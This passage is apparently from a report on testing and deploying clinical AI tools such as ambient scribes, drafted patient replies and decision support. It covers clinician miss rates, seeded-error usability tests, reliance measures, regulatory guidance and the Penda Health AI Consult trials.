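At the UC Davis rate of 5.3%, a hospital that produces 10,000 notes with a scribe would have about 530 drafts with a serious error. How many remain after review depends heavily on the quality of that review. As in the earlier residual-error formula, the number is 530 multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss.

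| Share missed | Source of the figure | Notes still containing a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Invented, as a hopeful case | 53 |
| About half | Physicians signing dictated notes | About 280 |
| 2 in 3 | Physicians checking replies to patients | About 350 |

The two measured rates come from different tasks. A physician who attended the visit might do better than the physicians in Biro's study, who had never met the patients. The starting figure is also uncertain. It rests on only 19 drafts, so by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 8%. The table shows that a hospital with an excellent scribe and an unknown miss rate could have 50 dangerous notes or several hundred. It can't be used to predict how many patients a hospital would harm, because someone notices many serious errors before they do any damage.

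### What edits reveal about review

Hospitals rarely know their miss rate, so they may use how much clinicians edit as a rough substitute. The scribe's vendor gave UC Davis editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

A physician who signs a draft unedited may have read it carefully and found it correct. In the rated sample, 68% of drafts received the top quality score. If physicians had changed only the errors that worried them, many more than 14.9% of notes should have been left unedited. Much of the editing must have been for other reasons, such as style or extra detail.

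The ear, nose and throat surgeons gave the top score to all 26 drafts they rated, but they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Heavy editing in that department is better evidence of how the surgeons like their notes written than of the scribe's accuracy.

Edits don't prove that someone caught the errors, either. Between seven and nine of the physicians in Biro's study sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per reply edited the text but left the dangerous part in.

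Reports of how much clinicians edit AI drafts can also be misleading. In the Gold Coast study, the wording of the scribe's drafts and the final notes had an average overlap score of 58% across 21 pairs. In the abstract, this is reported as clinicians accepting 58% of the scribe's outputs "without modification", but it does not mean that 58% of notes were left unedited.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes at UC Irvine. Of these passages, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Only 7.2% involved changes of tone or certainty. One clinician corrected "Keppra one pump" twice a day, a meaningless dose of an epilepsy drug, to 500 mg. These clinicians were plainly checking facts. But the researchers chose only notes that clinicians had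 edited, and they did not look for errors that remained.

A 180-word draft takes about 45 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, so a doctor who signs it five seconds after opening it has not read it all. A long delay is only weak evidence that the doctor read the draft, because they may have been on the phone. To learn how many errors get past review, hospitals need to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, and to keep doing so after launch.

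### Designing drafts that people can check

Only indirect evidence supports most ideas for making drafts easier to check. The most obvious idea is to link each statement to its source in the recording or transcript. A doctor who doubts the aspirin instruction could then check it in seconds. Menz and colleagues supplied transcripts and pictures of the medicine boxes with their scribe's reports. They found this material was enough to correct all ten omissions that remained when the scribe used video, but they did not test whether a busy pharmacist would have consulted it.

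Many users would not open the sources, judging by the trivia experiment, in which most participants never opened one. The tool could show the relevant line of the transcript beside each statement about a drug or diagnosis, without requiring a click. Source links cannot reveal omissions, so the tool could also list the parts of the conversation that the note doesn't use. A remark about weight loss would then appear even if the draft left it out. The list would have to exclude small talk, or nobody would read it, but the software could mistakenly filter out the remark about weight loss too.

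The tool could also highlight every dose, allergy and negation, because one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a note. In the dictation study, software changed a statement that a patient "disagreed with this recommendation" to "did agree", and shortened a list of four allergies to one. O'Kane and colleagues describe a transcription tool that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Guo's findings suggest highlighting diagnoses and test orders too.

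Highlighting parts of a draft can lead people to stop reading the rest, much as the breast-screening readers looked less at cancers the software had not marked. Highlighting every item of a chosen kind is therefore safer than highlighting only those the model flags as doubtful. Highlighting also cannot mark an allergy that the draft leaves out. A fixed allergy field that stays visibly empty until someone fills it in would make the gap easier to notice.

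A checklist helps the reviewer spot information missing from the draft. Participants in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* thought that prompts about missed assessments, such as the patient's risk of self-harm or history of offending, could act as a safety net. They also worried that an AI's summary might anchor the clinician's thinking. One way to reduce that risk is for the doctor to write down, before opening the draft, the two or three things the note must include. This is another use of cognitive forcing, so it suits complicated visits better than routine ones.

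The checklist items should be based on the type of visit, not the draft. For back pain, they might include numbness, bladder control and fever. The clinician should tick the answers, not the scribe, because a scribe that has to complete every field may write "no fever" when nobody asked about fever. Readers would then see a false reassurance instead of a gap.

If the doctor reviews the draft before the patient leaves, the visit is still fresh in the doctor's memory and the patient can help check the note. In one comparison in O'Kane's review, scribes produced a first draft about a minute after a 15-minute visit. The doctor could then read out the diagnoses, medicines, allergies and plan, and leave the rest of the note until later. The patient could correct mistakes, such as a listed anxiety medicine that their spouse takes. This would take a minute or two, which is a lot of a ten-minute appointment.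 None of these studies measured how many errors such a review would catch, but errors in these parts of the note are the most likely to hurt someone.

Shorter drafts contain fewer statements to check. O'Kane and colleagues found that notes grew longer in several studies of scribes, and one study in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that AI replies to unhappy patients were about three times as long as clinicians'. But a tool can also shorten a draft by leaving out something important, and some Gold Coast clinicians valued scribes because their notes became more complete. Designers can start by cutting pleasantries, repeated history and general health advice, and can keep the doses, results and plan in the same place every time.

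Finally, someone has to decide how long to keep the recording. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate, and patients have good reasons to want it. In one study they review, 81.6% of patients consented to a scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after hearing about data storage and the companies involved. Some said they would censor what they told the doctor.

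Once the recording is gone, however, nobody can check whether the doctor said 16 hours or ten minutes. If the hospital deletes recordings a fixed number of days after the visit, it could delete one before the doctor reviews the note, since one dictated note waited 146 days for a signature. It would be better to start counting when the doctor signs, and to leave the patient enough time to read the note and object. The hospital should tell patients how long it will keep the recording, even if fewer of them then agree to be recorded.

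### Whether checking uses up the time saved

A rough estimate from one emergency department is that an AI scribe saves about two minutes per note, after counting the time clinicians spend reading and adding to its drafts. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that typing the 248 final notes from scratch would have taken 17.4 hours, while reading the scribe's drafts would take 3.1 hours. Clinicians also added 18,140 words to the drafts, which would take another 5.8 hours at the same typing speed.

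Saving two minutes per note is useful, but the estimate allows only for reading the draft at normal speed. If the doctor spends another two minutes comparing the draft with the transcript, the tool saves no time. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A trial of two commercial scribes found modest changes in the time doctors spent on notes, and only one of the products did better than usual care.

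A hospital can reasonably buy a scribe to improve conversations with patients, even if it saves no time. On the Gold Coast, 79% of staff who answered a survey said the scribe improved consultations by letting them focus on the patient, and 84% said it made them more efficient. In the same survey, 47% had seen hallucinations. A hospital should therefore not fill the time it expects to save with extra appointments, because staff would have less time to check the scribe's drafts.

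The case for drafted replies is weaker. In one trial in Hu's review, physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading messages, took just as long to reply, and sent longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, reports that use of the drafts was low, time savings were inconsistent, and the drafts almost always needed editing.

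Newer models have not obviously solved this. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared real replies with drafts from several models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, the drafts often contained errors and unnecessary detail and left out relevant follow-up questions. Editing a draft could take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

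Some drafts are still useful. According to Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, physicians in an earlier study judged 58% of GPT-4's replies acceptable without editing, but 7% were unsafe if left unedited. A clinic could limit drafting to routine requests, such as appointment questions, and leave messages about new symptoms for a clinician to answer without a draft. Sorting software would sometimes classify a message about a child with ketoacidosis as routine, so the clinician would still have to read what the patient wrote before seeing the draft.

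How much time a summary saves depends almost entirely on how people use it. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis in which clinicians spent just over five minutes reviewing a patient's chart. Fully checking a summary for omissions would take at least as long. They recommend treating a summary as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reading the record. For example, a doctor can use it to find the cardiologist's letter and then read the letter. That saves some searching, and the doctor bases the decision on a document they have read.

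## Testing before release whether users catch errors

A tool can be more accurate than its users and still barely improve their accuracy. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 223 dermatologists classified 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right about 19 of the 24 lesions, or 79%. The dermatologists were right 64% of the time alone and 65% with the advice.

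Anyone who knew only the 79% would have badly overestimated the benefit and could not have predicted how many of the AI's errors the dermatologists would catch. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that two systems with the same technical performance can lead to entirely different clinical outcomes because clinicians interact with them differently. A hospital therefore has to test the users and the tool together, using some outputs it knows are wrong. Researchers planted such errors in the trials on mammograms and ChatGPT's advice, and a manufacturer or hospital can do the same before release.

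### Setting up the test

Suppose a hospital wants to test a tool that advises doctors to stop an anticoagulant. It should recruit doctors who will use the tool, including junior doctors and those who work nights, and exclude anyone who helped design it. Participants should get only the training that future users will get.

The team builds the cases from the hazard log, with at least one case for every error that could seriously harm a patient. If the log lists out-of-date kidney results, one recommendation in the test should rely on an out-of-date result. Mistakes the model made during accuracy testing are the best source of seeded errors, because errors that people invent may be easier to spot. Specialists who haven't seen the tool's advice should agree on the right answer to each case before the test.

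Some of the seeded errors should be omissions. Karraz and Shahin hypothesize that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, regardless of what they know about how often the tool misses things. They offer no data for this, but a seeded test could provide some. The team would include cases where the tool should have given a warning but didn't, then compare how often doctors find the problem with the silent tool and with no tool.

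Because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, the team should test more than one error rate. Testing only at a realistic rate is slow. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a doctor will see about one error in 50 cases, so 60 doctors provide only about 60 chances to catch one. A practical compromise is to give some doctors ten errors in 50 cases, to learn which kinds they miss, and the rest one error in 50, to see how much the catch rate falls. Both groups need dangerous errors as well as trivial ones, and the team should report the results for each kind separately.

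The test conditions should resemble those on the ward. If doctors normally have two minutes for a decision and take phone calls during it, participants should too. They should know that the tool can be wrong, as they would in practice, but not how many errors the test contains. Afterwards, the team should show them which outputs were wrong, as Küper and colleagues did.

Doctors also need to handle some cases without the tool, for comparison. Half could do the first 25 cases with the tool and the other 25 without it, while the rest do the reverse, so that an easy set of cases doesn't make the tool look better than it is. The team should also vary which cases contain errors. In the dermatology experiment, unaided accuracy was 67% on the lesions paired with right advice but 51% on those paired with wrong advice. The wrong advice happened to fall on harder images, so it is less clear how the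 same doctors would handle wrong advice about an easy one.

The team writes down what counts as passing before anyone takes the test, so that it won't be tempted to accept a disappointing result. It can work out the passing score from the hazard analysis. If the tool would wrongly advise stopping the drug for about ten patients a year with a recent clot, and the hospital will accept an average of one such error a year going uncaught, doctors may miss no more than 10% of these errors.

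### Measuring responses to right and wrong outputs

The two basic measures use the same *m* and *f* as the earlier formulas for residual errors:

$$\text{wrong outputs rejected} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs that users reject}}{\text{all wrong outputs}} = 1-m$$

$$\text{right outputs accepted} = \frac{\text{right outputs that users accept}}{\text{all right outputs}} = 1-f$$

For yes-or-no advice, the accuracy of the final decisions follows from these and the tool's error rate *e*:

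$$\text{accuracy} = e(1-m) + (1-e)(1-f)$$

The team then subtracts the accuracy of unaided work to find out whether the tool helped. In the invented example below, doctors test two screen designs for the same tool. Each design shows 1,000 outputs, 900 right and 100 wrong.

| Measure | Unaided | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs accepted | – | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | – | 80 of 100 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
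| Right outputs accepted | – | 880 of 900 (98%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Correct final decisions | 85% | 96% | 82% |
| Difference from unaided work | – | +11 points | −3 points |
| Average time per case | 90 seconds | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |

With design B, doctors accept right and wrong outputs equally often, and they make worse decisions than they would without the tool. A manager who looked only at the overall acceptance rate would miss this, because the rate is 90% for both designs. That equals the tool's accuracy, so the manager might conclude that doctors trust the tool as much as they should. Design B also halves the time per case, so a hospital that measured only acceptance and speed would probably choose it.

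These measures still don't show whether the tool misled anyone, because a doctor who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. To find out, researchers ask users for an answer before and after they see the advice. When the advice is right, *relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that users correct. When the advice is wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that users keep. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree, because the user may have stuck to their own judgement.

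Asking users to answer before they see the advice can distort a test, because it is a form of cognitive forcing and tends to make people follow advice less. If the finished tool will show its advice immediately, the main test should too, and the hospital can use separate cases to measure how users perform without the tool.

### Separating too little trust from poor judgement

Two users can make equally bad use of a tool for different reasons. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It distinguishes between the loss caused by following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss caused by being unable to tell when to follow it. It measures both against how well a perfectly rational decision-maker would do on the same task.

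In a simplified, invented example, two doctors each disagree with a tool about 100 cases. For each doctor, the tool is right in 60 cases and the doctor is right in 40.

| | Dr Adams | Dr Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the doctor follows the tool | 20 | 60 |
| Cases in which following it was right | 20 | 36 |
| Correct final decisions | 60 | 52 |
| Most correct decisions possible at that rate of following | 60 | 100 |

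Dr Adams never follows a wrong output but ignores 40 good corrections. All of Dr Adams's errors come from following the tool too seldom, so evidence of its track record might help. Dr Brown follows the tool in 60 cases, the same number in which it is right, but picks those cases no better than chance. Better evidence on the screen, or training in how to read it, might fix this, but telling Dr Brown to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, would not. Someone who followed the tool every time would get 60 cases right, and neither doctor does better than that.

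The example assumes that the evidence is enough to settle all 100 cases. In a real test, the information on the screen will not be enough to tell some cases apart, so researchers have to estimate how well a rational person could do with it. If the hospital blamed users for missing errors that nobody could have seen, it would choose the wrong remedy.

### What the dermatologists did with the advice

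Küper and colleagues published enough detail to show why the choice of measure matters. The dermatologists in their study had an average of 15.5 years of experience and made 5,352 decisions.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

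After wrong advice, the dermatologists' final answer was wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases, or 56%. That figure overstates their overreliance, because 543 of those answers were already wrong before the advice appeared. The dermatologists kept 487 of the 569 right answers that the AI contradicted, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%. But they corrected only 139 of 1,384 wrong answers after right advice, a relative AI reliance of 10.0%. Their main problem was underreliance, and the more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

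Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and on average they moved slightly further towards right advice than wrong advice. Yet 14% of right answers became wrong after wrong advice, while only 10% of wrong answers became right after right advice. The scoring may explain some of this apparent conflict. Küper and colleagues treated any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a doctor who only became unsure after wrong advice counted as misled.

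Always adopting the AI's answer would have been more accurate overall, but it would have meant accepting all five of its errors. This is a reason to set separate pass marks for accuracy and for catching dangerous mistakes.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Asking users how much they trust a tool is much easier than counting the errors they catch. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study that measured both, with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation; 10 of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7 before learning whether it was right.

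After adjustment for other factors, participants' trust was about 0.8 points lower in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), and they rejected about 16% of the right ones (112 of 680). In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 when the first wrong recommendation appeared, but 16 of the 34 participants accepted it anyway.

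A hospital that had used only the questionnaire might have concluded that its staff could spot bad advice. Some participants may have doubted the advice but accepted it anyway. Others may have had no doubts, since an average can fall when only a few people become very suspicious. Choudhury and colleagues did not test which explanation was right.

High trust is also a poor target. In the dermatology experiment, people who reported more trust in the AI corrected more of their own mistakes but also abandoned more correct answers. A questionnaire can help a team find out why people accepted errors, provided the team also counts how many they accepted.

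The pilot's figures are a poor estimate of what would happen in a clinic. Participants came from a paid online panel that did not verify their credentials, and many of the nurses may not make such diagnoses at work. No participants worked without the tool for comparison. In one set of cases, participants had 45 seconds to respond, and the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Without those responses, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones. The result for wrong advice barely changes, but a hospital should still decide in advance how to count cases where time runs out.

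Even with good data, whether people rely on a tool too much depends on how "too much" is defined. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions that researchers use. The table applies them to both experiments, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Reliance is excessive if people accept | Küper and colleagues | Choudhury and colleagues |
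|---|---|---|
| A larger share of outputs than the tool gets right | No (67% against 79%) | Yes (66% against 48%) |
| Wrong outputs more often than right ones | No (56% against 70%) | No (50% against 84%) |
| Wrong outputs that spoil a right first answer more often than right outputs that correct a wrong one | Yes (14% against 10%) | Unknown, because nobody recorded a first answer |

A supplier that picks its definition after seeing the results can therefore often find one that suits it.

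### What standards and guidance ask for

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, was published in 2015 and amended in 2020. It sets out a process for analysing, specifying, developing and evaluating usability as it relates to safety, covering the risks of both correct use and use errors (IEC, 2020). The standard applies to medical devices in general, and IEC's description does not specifically address wrong advice from an AI.

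The equivalent in the United States is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). According to the consultancy Research Collective, the August 2026 revision updated the definitions and the rules on documentation but kept the core process from 2016. Under that process, the FDA expects manufacturers to test the final design on people who represent the intended users, in realistic conditions that may include dim light, alarms and distractions. The test has to cover every critical task, meaning any task where a mistake could cause serious harm, and manufacturers should define success for each task beforehand. Participants may think aloud in earlier trials but not in this final test, because people don't do so when they use a device at work.

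The guidance does not explicitly call for seeded errors, but it implies a need for them. If overlooking a wrong dose could kill a patient, checking the dose is a critical task, and nobody can test whether users perform it unless some of the doses are wrong. If a manufacturer left wrong doses out of usability testing because it considered them model faults rather than use errors, users' responses to them would go untested, since accuracy testing doesn't cover those responses either. A hospital should ask the supplier whether its usability test included wrong outputs and how many users caught each one.

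The FDA may not see new test results when only the model changes. In a town hall on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave the example of a manufacturer that improves the algorithm in its software for detecting gut lesions but leaves the screen, users and instructions alone. It only has to submit a conclusion and a short summary about human factors. The officials stressed that this rule applies to what manufacturers submit, not what they test. Even with the same screen, users may catch a smaller share of the new version's errors.

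DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support. It came from a consensus process involving 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, and focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Researchers following its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, describe the intended users and how the tool will fit into patients' care. Because the guideline covers reporting, researchers can follow it without deliberately adding errors to test whether users catch them. CONSORT-AI, a related guideline for full trials, calls for an analysis of error cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. That analysis is useful, but a small trial of a good tool may contain too few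 dangerous errors to show how often users miss them.

### How many users a test needs

The FDA recommends testing with at least 15 participants from each group of users, such as nurses and physicians. This is enough to find common design problems. If a layout confuses one user in five, there is a 96% chance that it will confuse at least one of 15 participants.

It is far too few to show that users rarely miss a dangerous error. Suppose each of *n* users sees the error once, and the true miss rate is *p*. The chance that all of them catch it is

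$$(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 18% and *n* is 15, this comes to about 5%. A perfect score from 15 users is therefore just about compatible with an error that slips past nearly one user in five. Statisticians call this 18% the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate. After a perfect score, the bound is

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Users who all catch the error | Miss rate could still be about |
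|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The hospital that set its limit at 10% would need to test 29 doctors and have all of them catch the error. To show a miss rate under 5%, it would need 59 doctors with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

Showing 15 doctors four errors each does not give 60 independent results, because a doctor who never opens the source links will probably miss several of the errors. If a test fails, the team should change the design and then recruit new participants before testing again, because a poor design will eventually pass by luck if the test is simply repeated.

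Few hospitals can spare 59 doctors for an afternoon. Manufacturers can recruit from several hospitals and share the results, although staff at other hospitals may work under different pressures. For the rarest and most dangerous errors, there may be no practical test that can prove users catch enough of them. The hospital can then add a control that doesn't depend on users noticing the error, such as a block on stopping an anticoagulant within three months of a recorded clot unless a second doctor agrees.

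### A sandbox for drafted messages

Testing a tool in live patient records is risky because a deliberately planted error could reach a patient. In *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, Gleason, Kidu and colleagues describe a sandbox at Johns Hopkins University, a separate environment where staff can try AI on real patient messages without affecting anyone's care. The team loaded it with 6,941 past requests for medical advice from the accounts of 497 older adults. Users can reconstruct an old conversation and compare it with a version in which the AI flags urgent messages and drafts replies.

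Even informal use revealed that some drafts were long and generic and did not address the patient's concern. The AI also sometimes attributed a patient's message to a carer because the patient had mentioned a spouse. People who tried the sandbox asked for more information about the patient so that they could assess the outputs, which suggests that the messages alone did not contain enough information to check them.

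Gleason and colleagues set out to show that the sandbox works. They did not measure the AI's accuracy or test whether clinicians catch its mistakes, but the sandbox would be a good place to do so. A team could add drafts that ignore signs of a blood clot, give clinicians their usual time for messages, and count how many of these drafts they would have sent unchanged.

The sandbox would first need to show clinicians the relevant parts of the patient's record and let them open the program without knowing Python, a programming language. The software that masks names and other identifying details would also need fixing, because it sometimes hid the names of medicines, and clinicians can't spot the wrong drug in a draft if the right one is masked in the original message. In a check, the software missed about 5% of identifying details, so the Johns Hopkins team continued to treat all the messages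 as confidential. Any hospital that invites more staff to take part would have to do the same.

### What laboratory tests miss

Participants in a test are usually less tired than the people who will use the tool. They have set aside an hour for it, whereas a ward doctor may see the same output at five in the morning after a night of emergencies. Testers could hold some sessions at the end of a shift to make the test more realistic, provided the hospital pays staff for the time and doesn't send them back to patients afterwards.

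Participants also know that someone is watching. The FDA warns that people in early design tests may be "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful", and the same is probably true of many volunteers in a final test. In the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, participants lost ten points for a wrong decision. On a ward, a wrong decision could harm a patient, but rejecting advice may mean waking a senior colleague or explaining a delay to an anxious family. Tests with only an accept and a reject button leave out these pressures, as well as the options of following part of the advice or waiting for another blood result. A realistic test should offer both options.

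Habit is the hardest thing to reproduce in a test, because a new user has not yet seen the tool be right 500 times in a row. Karraz and Shahin suggest that users find a tool's silence more reassuring as its good record grows, and the FDA notes that people forget their training over time. Participants in the pilot learned after every case whether the AI had been right, but clinicians often find out weeks later or never. A hospital could measure the effect of habit before release by having a few doctors work through practice cases for several weeks, with almost no tool errors at first and dangerous errors added near the end.

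## Introducing, monitoring and updating the tool

Even a good test uses prepared cases, so a tool that passes may still fail on the hospital's own patients, records and computers. The hospital should introduce it in stages, exposing more patients to it at each stage, and keep measuring its performance afterwards.

### From silent running to wider release

Silent running means operating a tool on live data without showing its outputs to the people treating the patients. The hospital compares the outputs with what later happens to learn how accurate the tool is locally. It also learns how many alerts staff would receive per shift and how often missing data affects the results. Accuracy is harder to measure once staff act on the outputs. If nurses respond to a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false, or early antibiotics may have worked.

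How long the tool should run silently depends on how common the condition is. If one patient in 50 develops it and the hospital wants to see 100 cases, it needs about 5,000 patients. The hospital should also decide beforehand what to do if a silent output points to an emergency that nobody is treating. For example, a senior clinician from outside the ward could review the most serious outputs each day and step in when the patient's record supports them.

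Next, a few clinicians use the tool on one ward, where an expert reviews the outputs daily and someone from the project watches how people work. Silent running can't show whether a nurse notices an alert or whether it arrives before the doctor decides.

These clinicians need training first, and the best material is the errors the tool made during silent running. General AI training was not enough to protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from wrong advice. A trainer can show users a wrong output alongside the patient's record, ask them to find the mistake, and then tell them how common such mistakes are. The trainer should also include some right outputs that look wrong, or users may simply learn to reject anything unusual.

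If the small start goes well, the hospital can release the tool ward by ward and use the wards still waiting as a comparison. Before the first ward starts, it should write down the conditions for withdrawing the tool. Each condition should specify a measurement, a limit and who can switch the tool off, including at night; "if safety concerns arise" is too vague. Withdrawing the tool can mean returning it to silent running so the hospital can investigate the problem without exposing patients to it.

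### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, checks the officers' notes during the visit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who examined an infant and heard a whooshing sound that can indicate a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and Njeri credits the tool with helping her find something she "would have missed on any other day".

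The first version of Penda's tool gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version from January 2025 runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing but does not have to act on.

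Penda found problems during testing and early use that accuracy figures would not have revealed. In one design, the check ran only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In another design, acknowledging one red alert could set off the next. After launch, Penda's staff watched clinicians at every clinic and found that advice arrived late because so many people were using the system at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up visits after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

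*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic and ran it silently for the others. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors.

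| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the results for diagnosis and treatment were compatible with no effect. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. This rate started at 35–40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues at each clinic explain the tool, coached individual clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Penda had also made the software faster, so the coaching may not account for the whole change.

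The study's raters saw only the written records, and a tool that checks notes could improve the notes more than the care. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.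 The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more. Experts again rated the records of clinicians with the tool more highly.

Clinicians in the trial received no extra incentives to use the tool, and many didn't follow its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Underreliance therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than overreliance, at least for red alerts.

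A review of red alerts can't show what the tool missed. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where the final treatment check was green. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The tick is useful for that, but it should mean "check complete", not "treatment approved".

### Why experience does not teach users when to doubt a tool

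Penda's clinicians learned from AI Consult. Among those who saw its alerts, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't see them. The clinicians had learned what the tool would flag, but these figures don't show whether they had also learned to recognize when it is wrong.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could learn from patients' outcomes that an AI's labels were wrong. In the first experiment, 105 physicians recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups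 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug was useless and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. After the last patient, the physicians in both experiments rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
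| Effective drug: patients given it | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: physicians' rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients given it | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: physicians' rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices made the AI's labels look right. At the average rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group received the drug. A physician who compared total recoveries would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients correctly. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare the two groups only among patients who received the drug, or only among those who did not. In the second experiment, physicians treated most of the "high sensitivity" patients and saw most of them recover. They left few of these patients untreated, so they had little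 evidence that the patients would have recovered anyway.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. Doctors learn to trust established classifications, and these physicians had no medical knowledge of the invented disease and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. In practice, a doctor would also have the patient's history and test results. But learning from outcomes was easier in the study than on a ward, where many patients go home before anyone knows whether the tool was right.

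In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how strongly the labels influenced their treatment decisions, so a hospital can't assume that sceptical staff will discover a tool's errors for themselves.

### Feedback that users can learn from

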